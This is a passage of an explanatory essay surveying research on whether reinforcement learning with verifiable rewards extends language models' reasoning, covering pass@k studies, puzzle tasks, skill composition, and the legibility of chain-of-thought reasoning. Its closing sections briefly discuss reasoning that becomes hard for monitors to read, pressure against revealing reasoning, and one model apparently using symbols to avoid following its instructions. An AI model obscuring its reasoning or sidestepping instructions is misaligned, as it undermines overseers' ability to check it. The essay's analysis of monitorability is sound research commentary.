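Yue and colleagues' results are less uniform than their summary, which says that base models "consistently" come out ahead at large *k*. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, using six algorithms. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, all six trained versions slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts, scoring 96.4% to 97.4% against its 96.2%. On new problems from the same source as the training data, three of the six also beat it, by less than a percentage point. The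 decline is clearer with longer training. With GRPO, pass@256 on those new problems fell from 68.3% after 150 steps to 63.9% after 450, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Over the same 300 steps, pass@1 rose only from 25.1% to 28.3%.

Yue and colleagues measured perplexity to check whether the trained models' solutions were already likely under the base model. Perplexity measures how hard a text's tokens are for a model to predict, on average. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens. For each of two AIME problems, they took 16 answers from a base model and 16 from its trained counterpart. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own answers.

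The test suggests that the trained model's writing style wasn't foreign to the base model, but it covered only two problems, and an average can hide a single surprising step.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every *k*, so pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. But R1 had learned to reason partly through RLVR, so the comparison can't show whether the distilled model's extra solutions came from R1's base model or from R1's reinforcement learning.

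Yue and colleagues limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, since even random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof. In their conference slides, they limit it further to RLVR as the open-source community practised it at the time. They also report a preliminary test of Mistral's reasoning model Magistral Medium, which they describe as near the frontier. It showed the same pattern, so small model size alone doesn't explain the result.

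### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that looks only at the final answer will sometimes reward a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Base models may therefore catch up with trained models at large *k* partly by luck.

To check whether the models had succeeded by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of its own 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that looked easy to guess, they found sound reasoning for five of six problems the base model had solved and four of six the trained model had solved. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the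 base model relied on luck more than the trained one did.

It can be hard to judge whether a model's reasoning is correct. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's AIME answers as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the model sets up the right equation after two failed attempts. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It also calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and the model reaches the correct answer, 73. Whether this solution counts as correct reasoning depends on whether the grader judges only the method or also the arithmetic.

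In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They compared the trained model from the DAPO project with its 32-billion-parameter base model. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

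They also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though its reward depends only on the final answer. The proof assumes that GRPO compares large groups of responses and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose 30% of a model's responses contain sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning reaches it 20% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.41 and the standard deviation about 0.49. Responses with sound reasoning get an average advantage of +1.00 and those with faulty reasoning get −0.43, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

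This is a good reason to distrust pass@k on problems with guessable answers. It is weaker evidence that training discovers new reasoning, because the proof would hold equally well if training only made the base model's existing sound reasoning more frequent. The comparison also depends on the judge. With 1,024 attempts, one mistaken approval is enough to count a problem as solved, and a judge that rejected terse but valid reasoning would put base models at a disadvantage.

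Yue and colleagues also found that the base model overtakes the trained one on programming problems when both get enough attempts. Lucky guesses can't explain this result, because a program has to pass every test and a guess will almost never do that. However, Wen and colleagues cite another research team whose trained model kept its lead on a newer set of programming problems, in tests with up to 1,024 attempts.

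### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's pass@256 can fall even if it learns to solve new problems, as long as it loses more problems than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted gains and losses separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 7,500 problems, going through the full set 20 times, and tested it on 976 others with 256 attempts at each. The base model solved 711 of the test problems at least once and never solved the other 265.

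After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had missed. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model's success rate on a problem stays the same and two batches of 256 attempts contain one correct answer between them, that answer is equally likely to be in either batch, so a problem gained through a single success is weak evidence of a real change. Five correct answers would all fall in the later batch only about 3% of the time. Of the 38 problems gained at the end of training, 21 were solved once and only three were solved five or more times. Of the 152 problems lost, the base model had solved 32 at least five times.

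Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so most of the losses must be real. The gains are less certain, because among hundreds of problems a few can show strong-looking results by luck. Chen and colleagues also point to 68 problems that the model solved at two or more consecutive checks during training, but every check used the same batch of base-model answers for comparison. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of never solving it in that batch. The problem would then look newly solved at most later checks, even if training had changed nothing.

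Chen and colleagues blame the losses on what they call overtraining. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each problem. If its true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight made up 16% of the training at first and 64% by the end. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two of the test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

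To test this explanation, they trained versions of the model only on problems with a given number of successes in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two harder test sets, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Plain GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight failures, but here each wrong answer received a reward of −1, so training made those answers less likely and raised the total probability of all other answers.

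However, a model can fail all eight attempts at a problem it is able to solve. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight. Some of the improvement may therefore be sharpening, where training makes rare solutions more common. Chen and colleagues ran each method once, on one training set, and note that larger models might behave differently.

Their experiments still weaken the argument from falling pass@k curves. Those curves show that ordinary RLVR wastes much of its training and damages some of the base model's abilities, but not that reinforcement learning can't add new ones.

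### Whether more randomness brings the lost solutions back

Raising a language model's temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more common, which might restore lost diversity. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. On AMC 2023, an easier competition than AIME, this meant raising it from 0.6 to 0.9. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Training had apparently made particular useful solutions less likely, and increasing randomness overall didn't restore them.

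Yue and colleagues tried a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. This is surprising because, at the theoretical optimum, a KL penalty preserves the balance between common and rare correct solutions. They don't explain the result, and it comes from one setting. Generating 32 answers per problem instead of 8 during training helped a little, probably because larger groups contain more of the rare solutions.

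### Whether longer training widens the range again

ProRL (2025) argues that most reinforcement learning experiments stop too early. As Yao and colleagues summarise the argument, a few hundred steps give a model too little time to explore. ProRL's recipe for prolonged training periodically replaces the reference policy, so the KL penalty stops pulling the model back towards its starting point. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

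In Yao and colleagues' analysis of a single choice of token, rare but better options gain probability only late in training, which would explain why the length of training matters. They confirmed this late gain in a simulation with three possible actions. However, their experiments with language models compare models after training, and don't track whether pass@k falls and then rises during it.

The available records of real training suggest the opposite. In Chen and colleagues' 140-step run, gains peaked early and losses accumulated. In Yue and colleagues' 450-step run, pass@256 kept falling until the end. These runs are too short to refute the claim about much longer training, but neither shows any sign of the second stage.

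Yao and colleagues have stronger evidence that the training method matters. They tested a version of GRPO that learns only from answers scoring below their group's average. Lowering the probability of wrong answers raises everything else in proportion, including correct solutions that the model has never sampled. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the number solved within 256 attempts was:

| | Base model | Plain GRPO | Method that emphasises wrong answers |
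|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 | 14 | 19 |

Chen and colleagues' method, in the last column, gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and reduces the reward for correct answers. Both teams started from the same base model and trained on the same set of problems, yet their base-model scores differ by two problems, so chance and differences in scoring can produce gaps of that size. The gains of three and six problems are more encouraging, especially since two teams found them, but they come from one small competition. On the other three test sets, Chen and colleagues' method stayed within half a point of the base model at 256 attempts, so its main benefit there was to prevent losses.

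Even plain GRPO did fairly well in Yao and colleagues' tests. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 22 AIME 2024 problems to the base model's 20, and matched it on two other competitions. The trained model did worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge, where pass@256 fell from 100% to 90.6%. It had trained only on mathematics, which may have caused some of this loss.

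### Mazes that the base model never solves

The clearest gains over a base model come from a task it could hardly do. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) gave mazes to a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images. The model had to list the moves from start to goal, such as "up, up, left". They trained it on 4,700 mazes with routes of one to five steps, then tested it on routes of up to ten.

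| Steps in the route | Base model, 1,024 attempts | Trained model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 61.1% | 100% |
| 4 | 17% | 29.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.6% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 41% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 8 to 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On five-step mazes, the trained model reliably reached solutions that the base model didn't find in 1,024 attempts, so the base model's coverage was not a hard limit. The reward made this easier because, unlike the usual RLVR reward, it gave partial credit for each correct move, counting from the start of the maze. A model that got the first three of five moves right could learn from them, even if it had never completed such a maze. Training also included shorter mazes, which the base model sometimes solved.

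The base model's failure is weak evidence that the mazes were difficult. It solved one-step mazes 26% of the time, about what random guessing among four directions would achieve. There are only 1,024 possible sequences of five moves, so someone who knew the route's length and guessed at random would solve 63% of the five-step mazes within 1,024 attempts, whereas the base model solved none. Its behavior on this task was worse than chance, and training replaced it with something useful.

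Random guessing could also solve many of the six-step mazes, so solving some of them in 1,024 attempts is not in itself a sign of skill. A guesser who knew the route had six steps and never doubled back would have 972 sequences to choose from. In 1,024 attempts, this guesser would solve about 65% of the mazes, while the trained model solved 41%. But the model solved 0.5% on a single attempt, against 0.1% for the guesser, so it had learned something that carried over to longer routes.

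Shen, Zhi and colleagues also tested the model on images of real maps, which it had not trained on. On maps of trails, its score improved from 2.29 to 1.47, where 1 is the shortest possible route. A copy of the model that had learned by imitating solutions to the same mazes scored 1.90. This suggests that reinforcement learning taught the model something about finding routes in general. The study is evidence that training can take a model beyond its base model, but it does not show that training can take one beyond human practice, because finding a short route through a maze is an ordinary human skill.

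### What solved problems reveal about strategies

A model may start solving a problem without learning a new strategy. Suppose a solution takes 150 routine steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 7 million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model will complete it 22% of the time. The problem would then count as newly solved under pass@256, although the model is using the same method with fewer errors.

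Training can also teach a model a new strategy without changing its pass@k. One model might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, and multiplies 101 by 50. Both get 5,050, so pass@k would be the same even if the second model had learned to use pairs through training.

Some of the rise in single-attempt accuracy may reflect better formatting rather than better mathematics. A checker normally looks for the answer in a particular place, such as inside a box at the end. Chen and colleagues found that accepting any boxed answer in the response improved the base model's scores on every test set. They conclude that early training partly teaches a model to present its answer in the expected form.

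Yue and colleagues' pass@k curves therefore don't establish their claim that RLVR does not produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns. The curves support a narrower claim, that after ordinary RLVR of a few hundred steps, models of this kind rarely solve problems that their base models can't solve in a few hundred attempts. Testing whether the methods were new would require sorting the correct solutions by method and checking whether the base model ever uses each one. This is difficult with competition mathematics because nobody knows exactly which methods the base model has already seen.

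## Tests built so that a new skill can be recognised

A new mathematics problem may be solvable with a method that is decades old. It is also much harder to search a model's training text for a method than for a problem, because people describe the same method in many different words.

Researchers avoid this problem by inventing tasks. If they make up the rules of a puzzle, they can be fairly sure that no solution was online. They can also fill a test with problems that the starting model fails. Ordinary benchmarks mix such problems with many easier ones. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL Grokking Recipe* that the average score then hides progress on the hardest problems.

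### A puzzle language that no model had seen

Their main test comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the strip of coloured tape each carries. The factory is made of pullers, which remove the first colour from the tape and send the robot in a direction that depends on that colour, and painters, which add a colour to the end. Solutions to the original game survived only as images. The researchers wrote new puzzles and a new text language for describing factories, so a language model could not have read the answers.

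In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The factory has no memory apart from the robot's tape and location. A natural solution therefore sends robots that have already shown two greens to a different puller from those that have shown none.

The starting model, an instruction-following version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If it attempted all 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Plain GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, because there were practically no successes to reinforce.

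Sun, Cao and colleagues got the learning started with partial credit, rewarding the model for the share of test tapes that its factory sorted correctly. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 factories fully correct. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. Each step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would give GRPO a correct factory to reinforce about every 13 steps. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

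Rad and colleagues' formula predicts a long plateau followed by a steep climb for any solution that starts out rare. The sudden rise could therefore come from slow compound growth rather than sudden insight.

Sun, Cao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can discover strategies the starting model could not carry out, though in easier settings it mostly sharpens existing ones. The first claim seems right for HAS, in the sense that nobody would have got a working factory from the starting model in a practical number of attempts. But the model probably built on related skills. In another experiment, the researchers replaced partial credit with practice on other puzzle families. The model succeeded on HAS after practising matching repeated colour patterns, but not after practising an equally hard family in which it had to read the colours as binary digits and compare numbers.

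They also argue that the puzzles need strategies unlike those of conventional programming. This is doubtful for HAS, because they themselves compare the factories to finite-state automata, a standard topic in computer science, and spotting a sequence is a textbook exercise for them. The model may have learned to express a known idea in a new notation.

Partial credit did not always work. On a harder family called PREPEND, the model's partial score rose a little and stalled, and the model never produced a fully correct factory.

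### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned Boden's three kinds of creativity into tests of what a model can do beyond its training problems. They generated mathematics problems from 40 templates so they could control exactly what a model practised.

In the test of exploration, a model practises counting rectangles inside an octagon and then has to count them inside a twelve-sided figure. In the test of combining skills, it practises finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

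The test of transforming requires the model to change its approach. The model practises counting the words that a small set of letters can form, which it can do by listing cases. The test problem asks for the number of *n*-letter words when there are *n* − 1 copies each of *a*, *b* and *c*. Listing cases becomes impractical as *n* grows, but the model can instead start from the 3ⁿ words possible with unlimited letters and subtract the three that use a letter too often (all *a*, all *b* or all *c*), which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

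After training, Qwen models improved clearly at exploring, only a little at combining and hardly at all at transforming.

*RL Grokking Recipe* repeated the three tests with programming. The model had to write a program that calculates where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. It trained on basic versions of six kinds of scene, such as a rotating container or several balls at once. It then solved 50–75% of slightly harder scenes, but fewer than 10% of hard ones. On scenes that combined two of the practised features, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%, much better than in *OMEGA*. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that combining simulations mostly means merging pieces of code, whereas *OMEGA*'s combined problems need new reasoning steps. Each practice task also required a complete working simulator, so the model had never learned the parts in isolation.

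Success also stayed near zero on the transforming test, which used special starting conditions that make the ball bounce back and forth in a perfectly regular cycle. However, a correct general simulator should handle these cases without any new idea. The failures may have come from small numerical errors, or may have occurred because the test required positions at a series of times.

Neither test of transforming rewarded the model for changing its approach. If listing cases earns rewards, training does not push the model to stop listing them. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, played its unusual moves in the same game it was trained to win. The near-zero scores therefore show that practising one method does not by itself produce another, but they leave open whether reinforcement learning would find the second method if training rewarded it. The shortcut in the letter problem is also ordinary textbook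 mathematics, so a model's failure to use it is little evidence about whether the model could go beyond human ideas.

### Whether practice on the parts is enough

Models seem to need separate practice at combining skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first used ordinary next-token training to teach a model a set of functions that change strings of letters. Suppose *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles every letter. The model might know that *f*("abc") is "cba" and *g*("abc") is "aabbcc", and then have to work out that *g*(*f*("abc")) is "ccbbaa".

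After reinforcement learning on such combinations, the model could handle new pairs of functions and chains of more than two. The ability carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. But in a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions alone made the model excellent at them but did not teach it to combine them. *OMEGA*'s models had also practised each skill separately, which may explain why they combined the skills so poorly.

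*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry with operations on lists, search trees and other data structures. One group of models was trained on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3]. Another was trained on sequences, such as that insertion followed by deleting the first item and then inserting 5 at position 1. The models trained on sequences also did well on single operations, but those trained on single operations improved little or not at all on sequences, especially ones that mixed insertions with deletions.

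Some of this gap is accumulated error, because one early mistake spoils everything after it. But accumulated error can't easily explain the result on tasks where the model had to work on several branches and then merge them. On these tasks, the models were almost perfect on single operations, but those that had practised only single operations quickly fell to near zero on the full task.

It is still unclear how much help a model needs before it can learn to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five arithmetic problems worked only if earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. Without them, the model didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the individual problems. The paper describes this as "in tension" with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues trained on easier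 combinations. A model that has never chained problems together may sometimes solve a two-step chain by luck, but it will rarely solve one with three to five steps, so it gets few rewards to learn from. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which extends the string task, also finds large gains at several chain lengths when reinforcement learning follows supervised training.

### Sorting solutions by their shape

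Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted a model's solutions by method and counted how often the starting model used each one, which is very hard to do with competition mathematics. Their task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, one way to reach 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

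Any such solution can be drawn as a tree, with the last operation at the root and the expressions it joins branching off below. Park and colleagues ignored the particular numbers and treated equivalent expressions, such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B), as one pattern. This leaves 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four.

Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained on puzzles with three and four numbers. The smallest model never trained on five-number puzzles, but its success rate on them, with 32 attempts at each, rose from 2% to 68%.

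In a second experiment, the researchers removed all puzzles built from the pattern A ÷ B + C and 14 related patterns. They then tested the model on ten puzzles for each missing pattern and collected 1,024 answers to each puzzle. For some of the patterns, the table shows how many of the 10,240 answers used the pattern correctly.

| Pattern missing from training | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
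| A ÷ B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A × B + C ÷ D | 32 | 6,570 |
| (A − B) ÷ C + D | 107 | 269 |
| A ÷ (B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| A ÷ (B ÷ C + D) | 0 | 438 |
| (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D | 0 | 21 |

The starting model wrote all 15 patterns at some point, but mostly for puzzles they didn't solve, and its overall success rate was close to that of random guessing. Training therefore taught it a real skill, when to use these patterns, but the patterns were not new. A puzzle built from one pattern can sometimes be solved with another, so the model may occasionally have earned a reward for using a missing pattern. Park and colleagues don't try to decide whether the result is sharpening or discovery.

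The models mastered balanced trees first, where both sides of the last operation involve about the same amount of work. Trees with most of the work on the right were usually the hardest. In 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, for example, the model has to write "8 ÷" before it writes the bracketed part that makes this a good start. Among four-number patterns where division is the last operation, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when it used a balanced pattern, 77% when the left side was heavier and 61% when the right side was. The gaps were smaller for the largest model, which at its best scored 91%, 83% and 80%.

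Models that learned from worked solutions instead of rewards mastered the shapes in a different order, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzles alone. Park and colleagues also looked at a 32-billion-parameter model that writes formal proofs. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of the examples it had imitated and 29% of its own proofs after reinforcement learning. The researchers had no copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the drop is only a hint that reward steers models towards solutions that are easy to produce.

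### Where checking and backtracking come from

Checking one's work and backtracking, which DeepSeek-R1 began to do during training, are the best-known candidates for skills that emerge from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) traced these habits to the base model. They gave two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both performed poorly at first, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

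Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits explained why Qwen did better after reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama on Countdown solutions in which another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used them often. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

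Llama improved just as much when every example reached a wrong answer, as long as the examples showed the habits. When the examples contained only filler text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so extra length alone didn't help. These controls are good evidence that the habits themselves mattered, at least in a game where trying and rejecting combinations is an obvious way to play.

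The habits can also come from ordinary human writing, though Gandhi and colleagues found them infrequent even in collections of mathematical web pages. They selected pages that contained the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on the result. Llama again caught up with Qwen after reinforcement learning. Training on similar text without the habits helped little.

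When the examples included all four habits that Gandhi and colleagues studied, reinforcement learning made the models check and backtrack more often, but set subgoals and work backwards from the target less often. Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another. Its method had become less like a person explaining a solution, but trial and error is not new. R1's backtracking is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces new ways of thinking.

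### How far combining skills can go

There is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine known skills when the reward requires combining them and the model sometimes succeeds. None of these experiments shows a model inventing a kind of procedure that people lacked, and they could hardly have shown this, because the researchers chose tasks they knew how to solve.

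A model that only combines known skills can still produce solutions very different from recorded human work. Yuan and colleagues' task has 24 basic functions, which form about 8 million different chains of five. A model that combined them reliably could solve problems nobody had written down. Its solutions would not be hard to understand, because anyone who knew the functions could follow each step. In mathematics or engineering, an unrecorded combination of known methods could be a valuable discovery.

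Most of these models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems probably have. There is some evidence that the results on combining extend to somewhat larger models and more realistic tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs instead of single problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. He and colleagues also found preliminary signs of their asymmetry in tasks where a model has to call software tools.

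Larger models know more basic skills and succeed more often at the start of training, so they should have more to combine and more chances to earn a reward. Frontier models are therefore more likely to solve invented puzzles, but we can't infer from this whether a larger model would find a different kind of procedure. In September 2025, GPT-5 was the only model Sun, Cao and colleagues tested that had much success on the medium Manufactoria puzzles, and no model solved the hard ones. None of these models had trained on the puzzles, so we can't tell from their failures what reinforcement learning could have taught them.

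How companies train their models may matter as much as the models' size. Sun, Cao and colleagues warn that in a large mixture of tasks, a model may attempt any one very hard problem too rarely to get past the plateau. They got past it on HAS by training on that family alone, and 1,000 steps of their training took about three days on 16 high-end processors. A large AI company could easily afford that for a problem it cared about. Finding a good way to give partial credit would be harder, because an unproved theorem doesn't come with test tapes for scoring partial solutions.

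## Whether written reasoning drifts away from human language

A model can change how it writes its reasoning without changing its method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) prints an example. The problem concerns particles that decay on their way to a detector. If their Lorentz factor, which measures how close they are to the speed of light, is about 20, one third of them arrive. The question is what factor would let two thirds arrive. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the calculation in one line:

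20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)

The line has no words, but a physics student could reconstruct it. The share that survives is about exp(−*d*/γ), where γ is the Lorentz factor and *d* depends on the distance. One third surviving at γ = 20 gives *d* = 20 × ln(3), and two thirds surviving then requires γ = *d* ÷ ln(3/2). This is the textbook method in a very compressed form. (It may not be typical of Sol, which had instructions to alternate capital and small letters and apparently used symbols to avoid doing so.)

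A model could also explain an entirely new proof in plain English. How strange the reasoning looks is therefore only weak evidence of how strange the strategy is.

### A reward that ignores the wording

R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded DeepSeek-R1, is the clearest case of training without any reward for readable reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning itself unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could find.

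The wording doesn't affect this reward, so training doesn't push the model towards or away from readable writing. The reasoning mostly stays readable because the base model learned to write from human text.

A KL penalty can help keep a model's writing close to its base model's, but R1-Zero's penalty was weak. Its weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed changes in the model's writing without tying it to the base model's.

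### English and Chinese in R1-Zero

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's multilingual training text, which was mainly English and Chinese. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) points out that DeepSeek doesn't report how often the mixing happened.

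Some of R1-Zero's reasoning was readable. In one sample from partway through training, the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation. DeepSeek chose this sample to show the model rethinking, so it is weak evidence of how readable the reasoning was on average, but it shows that a model can still write ordinary English after reinforcement learning without any reward for clarity.

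For R1 itself, DeepSeek set out to repair the writing. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of these came from R1-Zero, and human annotators had corrected them. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek then added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

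If English is the target language and 150 of 200 words are in English, the reward is 0.75. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct solution entirely in Chinese scores no better than a wrong one entirely in English, so the incentive to use the target language was strong.

When DeepSeek compared training with and without the language reward, the reward left results in mathematics about the same and made results in programming slightly worse. Mixing languages therefore probably contributed little to R1-Zero's mathematical ability. However, the reward measures only which language the words belong to. A solution in shuffled English words would get full marks, so the comparison doesn't show how making the reasoning clear would affect results.

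*Cross-lingual Collapse* reports that as reinforcement learning went on, models went back to reasoning in the language that had dominated their original training text, and their performance in languages with little training text fell badly. The reasoning stayed in a human language, but a user who had asked a question in one of those other languages might no longer be able to read it.

### Measuring how readable the reasoning is

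A model's written reasoning can become strange while remaining in English. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported odd recurring words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe this as a departure from standard English, with models using words in ways that seem unnatural to human readers. They also mention a later OpenAI report on misbehaving agents, which included "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI presumably added these because it thought readers would struggle with the originals.

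Such excerpts show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Davies and Bearman therefore propose that developers publish an average legibility score. A language model would rate each piece of reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Its developers would first calibrate its ratings against those of people, because a language model may be able to follow text that a person can't.

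*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) used a similar automatic rating of legibility to compare training methods on four sets of reasoning problems. Rewarding only correct answers produced the least legible reasoning, 2.1 points below the starting model. Rewarding only faithfulness, meaning that the model uses its written reasoning to reach its answer, raised legibility by 1.5 points. A method that combined the two goals scored 94.1, apparently out of 100.

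These numbers support both sides. Training on correctness alone did make reasoning harder to read, as one would expect if nothing in the training keeps the wording readable. But the faithfulness-only model had the highest readability score, so it must have reached at least 94.1. The starting model therefore scored at least 92.6, and the least readable model about 90 or more. In this experiment, readability fell slightly from a very high level.

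Different measures could give a different ranking. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats reasoning as more legible if it is short, doesn't repeat itself and seldom changes direction. It also tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue from the first part of the reasoning. Sol's one-line calculation would score very well on length, but a weaker model might fail to continue it. The same model might do better with a long solution that explains every step twice, despite that solution's poor score on length.

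Developers' own accounts mostly describe readable reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* called models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, which Davies and Bearman quote, called the model's reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but also found Argon harder to monitor than earlier models. Of the three leading developers, only Google DeepMind has legibility figures that match the measure Davies and Bearman propose.

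These are companies' evaluations of their own products, and outsiders usually can't check them because they don't have the raw reasoning. The samples OpenAI published for Astra and its predecessors do broadly support these evaluations, though. GPT-5.5's reasoning reads like hurried notes ("We need answer multiple choice"), with articles and verbs missing, but it is easy to follow.

### Shorthand, residue or pressure

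There are at least three explanations for the strange writing that does occur.

Unusual language in a model's written reasoning could be efficient shorthand. If a symbol or an odd word stands for a longer thought, a model that uses it can fit more reasoning into the same number of tokens and make fewer mistakes. Training would then reinforce the shorthand because it helps.

Odd wording could also be a meaningless residue of training. Suppose an odd word appears in a quarter of a model's answers and has no effect on whether they are correct. In a group of 16 answers, eight of them right, the word might happen to appear in three of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. Training would then make it more common. In the next group, it might appear mostly in wrong answers, and training would make it less common. These effects cancel on average, but not necessarily within a single training run.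 Biologists call the same process genetic drift, in which a harmless mutation can spread through a small population by chance.

The third possibility is pressure unrelated to correctness, such as a limit on length or a penalty for what the reasoning reveals. A model that has to be brief may drop words a human reader needs.

The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | If someone deletes the strange passages | If developers repeat the training | If developers change the rewards |
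|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Accuracy falls | Similar abbreviations return | Rewarding readability costs accuracy or adds length |
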